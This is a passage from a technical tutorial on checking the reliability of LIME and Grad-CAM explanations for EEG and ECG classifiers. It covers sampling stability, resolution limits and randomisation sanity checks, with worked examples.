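The kernel can only reweight existing copies. With σ = 5, a copy with 10 replaced segments has a weight of 0.67 and a copy with 20 has 0.45, so distance has little effect on the weights. With σ = 1, the first copy has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. Roughly 20 of the 1,000 copies then account for about two-thirds of the total weight, which is too few to estimate 30 scores.

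A better solution is to replace fewer segments. With a replacement probability of 0.1 per segment, the average copy has three segments replaced. Each copy then provides less information about any particular segment, so the user needs nearly three times as many copies for the same precision. The distance D still depends only on how many segments are replaced, so replacing a nearly flat stretch counts the same as replacing a large slow wave.

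### Random seeds and S-LIME

Two runs with identical settings can give different maps because each run draws its masks at random. With equal weights and fair-coin masks, the random error in a score is about 2s/√n, where s is the typical error of the surrogate's predictions and n is the number of copies. If s = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the error is about 0.013. Two segments whose true scores differ by 0.02 then appear in the wrong order in roughly one run in eight. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

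*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) measured this on a dataset with 30 measurements of each breast tumour. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and ran LIME 100 times on the same case. Each run made 1,000 altered copies of the case and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

LIME was less stable on a larger model of hospital data. The model predicted sepsis from 25 vital signs, laboratory values and patient characteristics over 24 hours, so LIME had 24 × 25 = 600 features. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 20 times for each of two patients and compared the selected features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top feature alone, the average index was 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for the other, so two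 runs agreed on the most important feature about a third of the time. For the top five features, the averages were 0.26 and 0.18. For comparison, two sets of five that share two features have an index of 2/8 = 0.25.

Their remedy, S-LIME, chooses the number of copies automatically. The Lasso adds features one by one, each time taking the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate does not yet predict. Let c₁ and c₂ be the estimated correlations of the two leading candidates. S-LIME accepts the first only if

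c₁ − c₂ > Z · √(2s²/n),

where s²/n is now the variance of the estimated difference c₁ − c₂. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have its own random error. Z sets the required confidence and is 1.645 for a 5% risk that the order would reverse. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many copies would make it convincing and starts again. A gap with a 20% risk of reversal, for example, calls for 3.8 times as many copies.

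With up to 100,000 copies, S-LIME raised the index for the top feature in the sepsis model to 1.0 for both patients, and the index for the top five features to 1.0 and 0.78. If two features matter equally, no number of copies will separate them, so S-LIME needs an upper limit on the number of copies.

Zhou and colleagues state that S-LIME controls only the variation from random sampling. The user still chooses the kernel width and the replacement values. If replacing parts of the signal with zeros creates misleading edges, S-LIME will produce the same misleading map every time. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may be unsuitable for a network trained on temporal data.

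### Two channels that show the same spindle

Neighbouring EEG channels often carry the same information, and LIME can misrepresent how a classifier uses it even without sampling error. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a spindle appears in channel C3, C4 or both, and 0 otherwise. In the chosen epoch, both channels show the spindle. The table gives the classifier's output for each of the four masks and the prediction of the best linear surrogate when all masks have equal weight.

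| C3 | C4 | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 1 | 1.25 |
| Kept | Removed | 1 | 0.75 |
| Removed | Kept | 1 | 0.75 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0.25 |

The score for C3 is the average output with C3 kept, which is 1, minus the average with C3 removed, which is 0.5. This gives 0.5, and C4 gets the same score by symmetry. The surrogate is g = 0.25 + 0.5·C3 + 0.5·C4. Removing either channel alone leaves the classifier's output unchanged, although a reader would naturally conclude from the surrogate that removing C3 lowers it by half.

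The surrogate's fit, usually measured by R², gives some warning of an unreliable explanation. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate is wrong by 0.25 on each of the four rows, so its squared errors total 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The squared differences between the outputs and their average of 0.75 total 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67.

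A classifier that needs the spindle in both channels outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0. LIME again gives each channel a weight of 0.5, with the same R² of 0.67, although removing either channel now changes the output from 1 to 0. The two maps are identical because the fits differ only in the intercept w₀, which a map doesn't show.

Narrowing the kernel doesn't fix the first map. If a copy's weight drops to 0.1 with one channel removed and to 0.01 with both removed, each score falls to 0.09 and R² falls to 0.17. The scores are now closer to the effect of removing one channel, which is zero, but they make the spindle look almost irrelevant.

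A user can detect this problem by removing each segment individually and comparing the change in the classifier's output with the segment's LIME score. In the sleep example, this takes 30 extra queries, and removing each window from both channels at once takes another 15. If a pair matters much more than its two segments do separately, the user can treat both channels in that window as one feature. In the example above, the combined feature gets a score of 1 and the surrogate fits perfectly, but the map no longer distinguishes C3 from C4.

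### Checks to run before reading the map

The surrogate's fit comes first, because the map consists of the surrogate's coefficients. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, define fidelity as

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the classifier's average output over the altered copies. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative value is worse than predicting the average every time. The user should calculate it on new masks that played no part in the fit. A surrogate with 30 coefficients fitted to 100 copies would reach an R² of about 0.3 on pure noise, simply because it has so many coefficients to adjust.

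Agreement on the decision is a weaker test than R², because a surrogate can nearly always make the same decision as the classifier and still be wrong about how much each window contributes. Neves and colleagues found that their surrogate's classifications of altered heartbeats matched the original classifier's with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 88 to 99%, and they concluded that the surrogate approximates the classifier adequately. But the average R² ranged from only 0.20 to 0.67, depending on the classifier and replacement.

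The next step is to repeat the explanation with about 20 random seeds and compare the top five segments in each pair of runs using the Jaccard index. Random choices of five from 30 segments would have an average index of about 0.1, so a value of 0.3 is above chance but still means that most of the highlighted segments change between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead use the average cosine similarity between the full sets of scores. This also reflects the size and sign of the scores, but one or two large scores can dominate it and hide changes among the rest. Reporting both measures requires no extra runs.

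When there are few segments, a user can run every possible mask once instead of choosing masks at random. This removes the sampling error, provided that the values replacing the masked segments aren't random. Nine windows have only 2⁹ = 512 possible masks, fewer than the 1,000 copies that Neves and colleagues made for each beat. This isn't practical for 30 segments, which have more than a billion possible masks.

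The explanation should be stable across random seeds before the user varies anything else, or it will be unclear what caused a change. The user can then move every boundary by half a window, double and halve the window length, and try at least two replacements, such as zeros and segments from other epochs blended in at the edges. Changing the boundaries changes the segments, so the user has to compare maps by their highlighted time points. If the same spindle stays highlighted throughout, the map is at least not a product of those choices. If the highlight moves with the boundaries or disappears when the replacement has smooth edges, the user should report the range of maps rather than a single one.

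A map can pass all of these checks and still be unfaithful, for instance if every replacement distorts the classifier's output in the same way. Removing the highlighted signal and comparing LIME with other methods are separate tests.

### Direct tests on EEG and ECG

Few studies test LIME's own reliability on biosignals. *EEG-Xplain*, with its conflicting results for two EEG models, is one of them.

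In an ECG study, Neves and colleagues looked at premature beats that their CNN had mistaken for normal ones. LIME highlighted the main spike of the heartbeat, which came slightly later in these beats than in the premature beats the CNN had recognised. When the researchers shifted the misclassified beats in time, the CNN classified them correctly. This is good evidence that the spike's position affected the decision, though it comes more from the shift than from the LIME map. Three readers also classified 20 ECGs before and after seeing the explanations, and two of them, including an experienced cardiologist, did slightly worse afterwards.

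Two other ECG studies propose improvements to LIME. *B-LIME* (Abdullah, Zahid and colleagues, 2023) adapts it for classifiers of irregular heartbeats by generating altered copies in a way that accounts for the signal's dependence over time. *Sig-Lime* (2024) reports no variation between runs and an average distance of 0.49 between the altered copies and the original, compared with 17.24 for ordinary LIME. Closer copies make the explanation more local, but they don't show that the surrogate imitates the classifier well. Repeatability is also easy to achieve in any version of LIME by fixing the random seed.

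Direct evidence that correlated EEG channels make LIME unstable is even harder to find. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to *An Explainable EEG-Based Human Activity Recognition Model Using Machine-Learning Approach and LIME* (Hussain, Jany and colleagues, 2023), but the earlier paper does not report it. Hussain and colleagues recorded six EEG channels from 75 older adults who were resting, walking, reading or moving a bottle between shelves. They trained a random forest on 20 features and showed LIME explanations for four examples, but did not repeat LIME on any example or measure its stability.

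A stability test has to repeat the explanation of the same example, because local explanations of different examples should differ when the classifier uses different evidence. Kundu and colleagues also cite a motion-sensor study in which explanations varied between examples, and relate this to correlated features, but such variation isn't instability.

There is still good reason to expect correlated features to cause problems for LIME. Many of the features in the study by Hussain and colleagues are relative band powers, the shares of total power in each frequency band, which must add up to 100% at each location. LIME for tabular data changes features separately, so it can give the classifier an input whose shares add up to 130% at one location. No real EEG could produce that input, but the classifier's output for it affects the explanation.

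Large studies often use LIME without a stability check. In *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions*, Singstad and Muten (2025) trained a CNN on more than 80,000 ECGs and added up LIME scores to find the most important leads for 30 heart conditions. The limb leads scored highest, and the chest leads typically scored little or nothing. Each map scored every sample of a ten-second, 12-lead ECG at 75 samples per second, or 9,000 samples in total. LIME was unstable with only 600 features in the sepsis model, so the individual maps need checking. Adding up many maps reduces random error but not a consistent bias from the replacement values. Singstad and Muten caution that their LIME software was meant for recurrent networks rather than CNNs, and they recommend a comparison with Grad-CAM.

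*A deep hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-BiGRU architecture with explainability for mild cognitive impairment detection* (2026) presents LIME explanations for two "representative" segments. *Gamma2Patterns* (Jahan, Murad and colleagues, 2026) ranks 62 EEG channels by the average absolute size of their LIME weights. Positive and negative errors don't cancel in this average, so a channel whose weight fluctuates around zero from run to run can rank above one with a small but consistent effect.

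## Compute a Grad-CAM map and know its resolution

Grad-CAM runs the network on the unaltered recording, forward once to get the feature maps and backward once to get the gradients, so the user doesn't have to design altered copies or compare random seeds. The user's main choice is which layer to explain, which determines the map's time resolution and whether it can separate electrodes.

### The formula, worked by hand

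For a one-dimensional signal, let Aₖ(t) be the value of feature map k at time point t, T the number of time points and y the score for the class. Each feature map gets one weight, its average gradient:

αₖ = (1/T) · Σₜ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t)

The attribution map is then

L(t) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(t) ),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues take y before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. After the softmax, the gradient would also depend on the scores of the other classes.

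Suppose two feature maps have four time points each, and the rest of the network computes y = 4·A₁(3) − 2·A₂(2) − 2·A₂(4).

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Gradient for A₁ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | α₁ = 1 |
| A₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Gradient for A₂ | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | α₂ = −1 |
| α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ | 4 | −1 | 2 | −2 | |
| Grad-CAM, after ReLU | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |

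The score is 8 − 2 − 4 = 2. Time points 2 and 4 both lower it, but ReLU sets them to zero, so they look the same as time points with no influence. If all the sums are negative, the map is blank. Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because they wanted only the regions that support the class. Negative regions of a photograph probably belong to some other object, and the maps located objects less well without ReLU. In sleep staging, however, a burst of alpha rhythm that is evidence against N2 may be what the user wants to see. To see it, the user can keep the sums from before the ReLU or compute a second map for the competing stage.

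Averaging the gradients distorts the map more in this example. Time point 1 has the highest value in the map, yet its gradient is zero, and changing A₁(1) from 4 to 0 would leave y at 2. Feature map 1 gets its weight from the gradient at time point 3, but Grad-CAM applies that weight at every time point. The variant HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each feature map value by its own gradient. Before the ReLU, it gives 0, −2, 8 and −4, which peak at time point 3 and sum to y.

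*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on images. On brain scans, Grad-CAM typically placed 1.65 times as much of its total score inside the tumour as a uniform map would, compared with 2.02 times for HiResCAM. On everyday photographs, where the objects were larger, the figures were 1.53 and 1.63.

### The layer after the map

Averaging the gradient loses no information if the gradient is the same at every position. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that this happens when the explained layer leads straight into global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. A network that gives every time point its own weight, as in the example above, can have very uneven gradients.

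With global max pooling, Grad-CAM can highlight responses that the network discarded. *SleepXAI* (Dutt, Redhu and colleagues, 2022) presented the sleep network that Sandhu and colleagues later rebuilt for their comparison. After its last convolutional layer, this network keeps only the highest of the 718 values in each of its 32 feature maps, so the gradient is zero at every other position. If an epoch contains three spindles and a feature map responds to all of them, Grad-CAM can highlight all three, although the network passed on only the strongest response.

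The sleep network's SELU activation function also allows negative values in the feature maps. A negative value times a negative weight is positive, so the map can highlight a moment just because a feature that counts against the sleep stage was weak there.

The map leaves out the network's final component, a conditional random field that adjusts each epoch's stage according to the stages around it. In Dutt and colleagues' tests, adding this component raised the F1 score for stage N1 from 0.48 to 0.63. Sandhu and colleagues computed their maps from the scores before this step, which is reasonable because the component does not process the EEG itself. But the map can't show when neighbouring epochs changed an epoch's stage to N1.

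### Time step, receptive field and upsampling

The time between adjacent map points is the product of all the strides before the explained layer, divided by the sampling rate. A layer's stride is how many points its window moves at a time, so pooling by 2 has a stride of 2.

Each map point also depends on a stretch of the recording called its receptive field. The calculation of its length, r, starts with r = 1 sample and a spacing of j = 1 sample. Each convolution or pooling layer of width w adds (w − 1) · j to r, then multiplies j by the layer's stride.

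Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used a network that makes a good example. It takes one second of EEG at 250 samples per second. Five convolutions over time have filters five samples long, and pooling by 2 follows each of the first four. The step is 2⁴ = 16 samples, or 64 ms. The receptive field grows to 5, 14, 32, 68 and finally 140 samples over the five convolutions, which is 560 ms. (This assumes that the layer combining the electrodes comes last, as in the paper's description. The researchers aimed for at least 125 samples.)

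They trained this network on simulated brain responses about 50 or 100 ms wide. Map points are 64 ms apart, so a 50 ms response can fall between two of them, and then the map can't peak inside the response whatever the weights are. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend that a target span at least two map cells in each direction, which here means 128 ms. They derived and tested this rule on images, but the geometry is the same. Each map point also draws on more than half the epoch. The map may show whether a response came early or late in the epoch, but it can't measure the response's latency or width. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found that Grad-CAM was among the least precise methods in time.

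The sleep network has a finer step but a longer receptive field. Its filters are ten samples long and it has only two poolings before the explained layer:

| | Simulated-response network | Sleep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 250 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Poolings by 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Step | 16 samples (64 ms) | 4 samples (40 ms) |
| Receptive field | 140 samples (560 ms) | 130 samples (1.3 s) |

Dividing 3,000 samples by 718 map points gives 4.18 samples per point, or about 42 ms. The true step is slightly shorter, at 40 ms, because the filters stop at the edges of the epoch and each convolution shortens its output by nine values. The first map point covers samples 1 to 130, so its centre is about 0.65 seconds into the epoch. Sandhu and colleagues upsample the 718 points to the full 3,000 samples. If the software simply stretches the map, it puts the first point at the start of the epoch. A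 spindle three seconds in would then appear about half a second too early, one near the end would appear too late, and only the middle of the epoch would line up. Plotting each point at the centre of its receptive field avoids this.

Within a 1.3-second receptive field, samples near the centre usually influence the map point more than those at the edges, because more paths through the filters connect them to it. A peak is therefore not necessarily blurred over the full 1.3 seconds. But two events half a second apart can both contribute to the same point, and you can't tell from a peak between them which one mattered.

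Upsampling adds no detail to the map. Linear interpolation turns a single high point into a triangle two steps wide at its base, which is 128 ms in the first network and about 84 ms in the sleep network. The curve's peak can only fall on one of the original points, even though the curve appears to have a value for every sample. Drawing the map as separate points or flat steps shows the spacing.

An earlier layer gives a sharper map. After the second convolution in the simulated-response network, the step is 8 ms and the receptive field is 56 ms. However, earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, which may occur in every class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was much worse at separating classes at shallower layers. Combining layers is a compromise. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a middle layer to the deepest one, the map's peak fell inside the smallest objects 21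 percentage points more often and inside the largest objects 1 point more often.

### Why the map may not distinguish electrodes

Many EEG networks, including those of Schirrmeister and colleagues, merge the electrodes into weighted sums in an early layer called a spatial convolution. Suppose two electrodes each have a weight of 0.5. Readings of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all become 1. The later layers receive the same number in all three cases, so a Grad-CAM map from any of them is also the same. Plotting software may still stretch the map over every row of the recording, which gives all the electrodes identical scores. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that Grad-CAM cannot rank channels in such networks.

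A map taken just before the spatial convolution still has a row for each electrode, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients over both electrodes and time, which removes the differences between the electrodes' weights. The classifier in the suppressor example subtracts channel 2 from channel 1. If the two channels are rows of one feature map, their gradients are equal and opposite, so they average to zero and the map is blank, even though the classifier uses both channels. In less extreme cases, an electrode scores highly because the feature is strong there, whatever weight the network gives that electrode. HiResCAM and Gradient × Input avoid this because they keep a separate gradient for each electrode.

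Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, applied Grad-CAM to a network that separated 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people. The network's convolutions combine all 19 channels. They note that Grad-CAM lacks precise electrode-level attribution, and supplement it with Gradient × Input. Their results still include a channel ranking labelled "GradCAM", which agrees closely with the ranking from Integrated Gradients (rank correlation 0.93). The differences between electrodes in the "GradCAM" ranking must come from Gradient × Input, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients, so the agreement is weak support for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM can show only timing in this network, and they report that their temporal attributions were comparatively unstable and revealed no consistent short-term patterns.

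With one channel, a Grad-CAM map leaves no doubt about which channel it refers to. But that channel may be the difference between two electrodes, such as Fpz–Cz in the sleep network, and no map can assign the activity to one of the pair. With two channels, processing each in its own branch and merging them late allows a separate Grad-CAM map for each. Removing each channel in turn and measuring the change in the output also takes little compute. Dutt and colleagues trained separate networks on two channels and reached 86.8% accuracy with Fpz–Cz and 82.9% with Pz–Oz. That comparison shows which channel is more useful alone, but a network given both might rely on them in different proportions.

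### Transformers and EEG foundation models

A transformer uses tokens in place of a CNN's feature maps. Each token is a list of numbers that represents one patch of the recording, and the network updates it in a series of blocks. *PhysioWave* (Chen, Orlandi and colleagues, 2025), a transformer for EMG and ECG, uses learned filters to split each channel into frequency bands, cuts the result into equal stretches of time, and turns each stretch into a token. After the last block, it averages all the tokens to make its decision.

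To apply Grad-CAM, the user treats the first number in every token as one feature map, the second number as another, and so on. The formula then gives one score per token. The map's time resolution is the length of a patch, so with one-second patches, two events within the same second share a score. Averaging the gradients is harmless at the last block of a network like the one Chen and colleagues built, because the network averages its tokens, which gives every token the same gradient. Some transformers instead base their decision on a separate summary token. The gradients for all the other tokens are then zero after the last block, so the user has to take the map from an earlier point.

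The receptive field is harder to limit. Self-attention lets every token take in information from the others, so after a single block a token can depend on the entire epoch and all the electrodes. A high score for the token that began as electrode C3 means the token matters to the output, but the information in it may have come from other electrodes.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the May 2026 benchmark of EEG foundation models, applied Grad-CAM to the last block of LaBraM, NeuroRVQ, REVE and CBraMod. A scalp map requires each spatial token to correspond to one electrode. The benchmark has no Grad-CAM maps for a fifth model, BrainOmni, because it compresses all the channels into 16 latent variables before the transformer. The benchmark's maps for EEGNet, a small CNN used for comparison, need caution for a similar reason, because they come from the final convolutional layer, and in the standard EEGNet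 an earlier layer has already merged the electrodes.

The benchmark's main method was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with extra rules for self-attention. Its maps were clearer and easier to interpret than Grad-CAM's, which is a judgement about plausibility. AttnLRP failed on two models, NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni, so the researchers used Gradient × Input for those. NeuroRVQ's tokens begin with values of around 0.01, and dividing by such small numbers inflated the scores about a hundredfold in each of its 12 blocks. BrainOmni rounds its latent variables to entries in a fixed codebook, a step with no usable gradient. AttnLRP and Gradient × Input gave similar scalp patterns on the four models where both worked, including EEGNet. BrainOmni's maps were the most diffuse, and the researchers suggest that its latent variables or the rounding step may be responsible.

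Using the last block for Grad-CAM is a convention and may be a poor choice. NeuroRVQ came close to its full accuracy with 6 of its 12 blocks, and REVE with 14 of 22. On three of four tasks, attention in NeuroRVQ's middle blocks matched the expected brain regions better than attention in its final blocks. Attention is a different quantity from Grad-CAM, but these results are a good reason to compute the map at several depths and report whether it changes.

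### Plain gradients and the variants of Grad-CAM

Plain gradients are computed all the way back to the recording, so they give a score for every sample on every channel. They need no upsampling, and the map keeps the individual electrodes even when the network has an early spatial convolution.

Their first weakness is noise. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet. A little extra noise in the EEG can move the input onto another piece and change the gradient sharply while the score hardly changes. Max pooling makes the gradient more jagged by passing it only to the larger of two neighbouring values.

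The second weakness is saturation, where the gradient vanishes because the output has levelled off. Suppose a network's output equals the strength of a spindle, up to a maximum of 1, and the spindle has strength 3. Making the spindle slightly stronger or weaker doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, although deleting the spindle would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Gradient × Input is also zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient from strength 0 to 3, which gives 1/3, and multiplies by 3 to recover the full effect of 1. DeepLIFT gives the same answer with a reference input of zero.

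Grad-CAM averages away some of the noise, but saturation after the explained layer affects it too. For example, at a predicted probability p, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own score by p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. If a user computes maps from probabilities and averages them over a night without rescaling, the epochs with the most confident predictions may contribute least to the average.

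Several variants change how Grad-CAM sets its weights:

- Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives so that repeated instances of a class all show up. It ignores negative gradients, so feature map 2 in the worked example would have a weight of zero instead of −1. Each feature map still has a single weight.
- LayerCAM weights each position by its own positive gradient. This makes earlier, finer layers more useful.
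- Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the input with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as the weight. This avoids saturation, but like LIME it feeds the network altered signals. It was about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods in the tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues.

If these variants are applied to the same late layer as Grad-CAM, they have the same time step and receptive field, and they can't separate electrodes whose signals the network has already merged.

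Guided Grad-CAM produces a score for every sample and channel. It multiplies the upsampled Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, which is computed like plain gradients but passes back only positive values through active units. All the fine detail therefore comes from guided backpropagation. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two animals were nearly identical. On an EEG, Grad-CAM would supply the broad timing for the chosen class, but the differences between electrodes might be similar for every class.

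## Randomise the weights and the labels

Guided backpropagation can give nearly the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with an X-ray from a children's bone-age dataset. The maps from before and after the trained network's weights were randomised were virtually indistinguishable, so they couldn't reveal anything about what the network had learned. The paper proposes two tests that detect this problem.

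### How to run the two tests

To test whether a map depends on the network's weights:

1. Compute maps for a set of epochs with the trained network, and note which class each map explains.
2. Give the output layer random weights, drawn as they would be before training, and compute the maps again for the same epochs and classes.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
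4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

The map has to be for the same class before and after randomisation, because a randomised network will often predict a different class, and that alone could change the map. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the biases and the batch-normalisation values, which rescale the activity in each layer. Leaving these in place would preserve part of what the network learned.

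To test whether a map depends on the labels:

1. Shuffle the training labels so that they have no relation to the recordings.
2. Train a new network of the same design until it fits the shuffled labels.
3. Compare its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network to more than 95% accuracy on its training data. It could reach that accuracy only by memorising examples, and it did no better than guessing on new data.

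A small network may be unable to memorise random labels for thousands of noisy EEG epochs. It would then have learned almost nothing, and the label test would add little to the weight test. Switching off dropout and other regularisation helps, but the network trained on true labels then needs the same settings.

In a diagnostic study, where all of a person's epochs have the same label, the user can also shuffle the labels between people instead of between epochs. A network trained on the shuffled labels can fit them by recognising individuals. If its maps resemble the original network's, the explanation method may be insensitive to the labels, or the original network may also have been recognising individuals.

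### Results on images

Adebayo and colleagues tested a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. Plain gradients did less well when Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal ran both tests on simulated EEG.

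For Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the explanations were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores remained high, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

*FedXCrop* (2026) reports results for each stage on crop-disease photographs. With only the classifier randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals. Some correlation is expected at this stage because the feature maps are intact and only their weights in the Grad-CAM formula have changed. Randomising the middle and early layers as well lowered the correlation to 0.15–0.18. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, still had a correlation of 0.81 after the last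 feature block was randomised, and *FedXCrop* concludes that it partly fails the test.

### Choosing a similarity measure

Maps that follow the signal's amplitude look alike by default. In Gradient × Input, the score of a sample is x · u, where x is the voltage and u is the gradient. Suppose another network has an unrelated gradient v. The sizes of the two scores are |x||u| and |x||v|, which share the factor |x|. If u and v are independent of the signal and equally variable, the correlation between the logarithms of the sizes is

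Var(log|x|) / (Var(log|x|) + Var(log|u|)).

This is exactly 0.5 if the voltages and gradients are all normally distributed with mean zero, even though the networks have nothing in common. It rises to 0.67 if half the epoch has ten times the amplitude of the other half. The signed scores have zero correlation in both cases, because x · u and x · v are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs.

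The user should therefore compare signed scores where the method produces them, which for Grad-CAM are the sums before the ReLU. If the published figure shows absolute scores, the user should test those too, because they are what the reader will see.

Smooth maps with no negative values also look alike under some measures, especially cosine similarity. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 1 and 2 have a cosine of about 0.96 because all the scores are positive. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after full randomisation, one type of map for medical images had a cosine of 0.963 with the original. The rank correlation was negative, however, and the top 10% of patches overlapped hardly more than by chance.

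The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the mean, variance and covariance of small patches. In the photograph test by Adebayo and colleagues, the SSIM between maps before and after randomisation was about the same for Grad-CAM as for the two methods that failed. SSIM is also awkward for EEG because the channel-by-time table doesn't preserve the layout of the head. Rank correlation and the overlap between the highest-scoring 10 or 20% of each map are better choices.

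Smoothness also makes the correlations less precise. The correlation between two unrelated maps with n independent values varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten values. Stretching the map to 3,000 samples doesn't make the correlation more precise, so the comparison should use the original map points and many epochs.

### Two reference values

A correlation of 0.39 is hard to judge on its own. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing maps with random noise, which gave values close to zero. But real maps can resemble one another in ways that noise doesn't. For instance, they may all fade at the edges of the epoch, or all peak in the middle because the researcher centred each recording on a heartbeat.

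Two other comparisons make better reference values. For a ceiling, train the network twice on the same data from different random starting weights, check that both versions are accurate, and compare their maps of the same epoch. For a floor, compare one trained network's maps of unrelated epochs, preferably from different people. The result of the weight test then has a position between the two:

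position = (randomised − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A position near 0 means that randomising the weights removed nearly all the similarity above the floor, and a position near 1 means that it reduced the similarity hardly more than retraining did. The example below uses invented average rank correlations for an imaginary sleep classifier.

| Comparison | Grad-CAM | Gradient × Input, absolute | Plain gradients, signed |
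|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained networks, same epoch (ceiling) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Trained and randomised network, same epoch | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| One trained network, unrelated epochs (floor) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Position | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

Grad-CAM passes this test, and absolute Gradient × Input fails. The test is inconclusive for plain gradients. Their maps have the lowest correlation between the trained and randomised networks, which would be the best result on its own, but maps from two good networks are also almost unrelated. The test therefore can't separate the effect of randomising from that of retraining.

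An untrained network can also be used to check a score meant to measure the quality of explanations. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) did this with networks that remove artefacts from EEG. On recordings with motion artefacts, one attribution-based score was 0.618 for the trained network and 0.639 for the untrained one. The paper concludes that this score is meaningful only if the network has already shown behaviour worth explaining.

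### Running the tests on LIME

Both tests also work on LIME, although Adebayo and colleagues did not include it. However, LIME can pass them because of sampling noise. If two LIME runs on the same network produce different maps, low similarity between the maps for a trained and a random network is weak evidence that LIME responds to the weights. *SAM* (2020), a study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, also found this noise in LIME maps of photographs.

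The first step is therefore to measure LIME's consistency on each network. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines this as the average rank correlation over all pairs of repeated runs with the same segments and settings. Ten runs give 45 pairs. If the sampling errors are independent, then approximately

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(C₁ · C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the consistencies for the trained and randomised networks. Suppose both are 0.3 and the observed correlation between the networks' maps is 0.2. That looks like a pass, but the underlying correlation is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The correction is itself unreliable when the consistencies are this low, so it's better to add altered copies until both are close to 1.

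Both networks should get the same segments and replacement values, and the correlation should be computed over the 30 segment scores rather than the 3,000 samples. The user also needs a rule for maps with no ranking. A randomised sleep classifier might give every altered copy almost the same probability of N2, which leaves all of LIME's coefficients close to zero. Grad-CAM has a similar problem when the ReLU leaves a blank map. Counting such maps as zero similarity would make the method look better than it is, so it's safer to report their number and leave them out of the average.

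If LIME's explanations stay similar after randomisation, the replacement values are a likely cause. Setting a large slow wave to zero changes the input much more than setting a flat stretch to zero, so even an untrained network may react more strongly to losing the wave. Repeating the test with segments from other epochs instead of zeros would show whether the similarity depends on the zeros.

### When a map should stay the same

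A sound explanation method can produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only one object. An untrained network responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network has to use it, so both maps can correctly highlight the digit.

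Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the deletion. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In both tasks, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, and in the second it highlighted the photograph that determined the label. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, therefore interprets a failed randomisation test as applying to one combination of method, network and task, rather than as showing that the method ignores weights in general.

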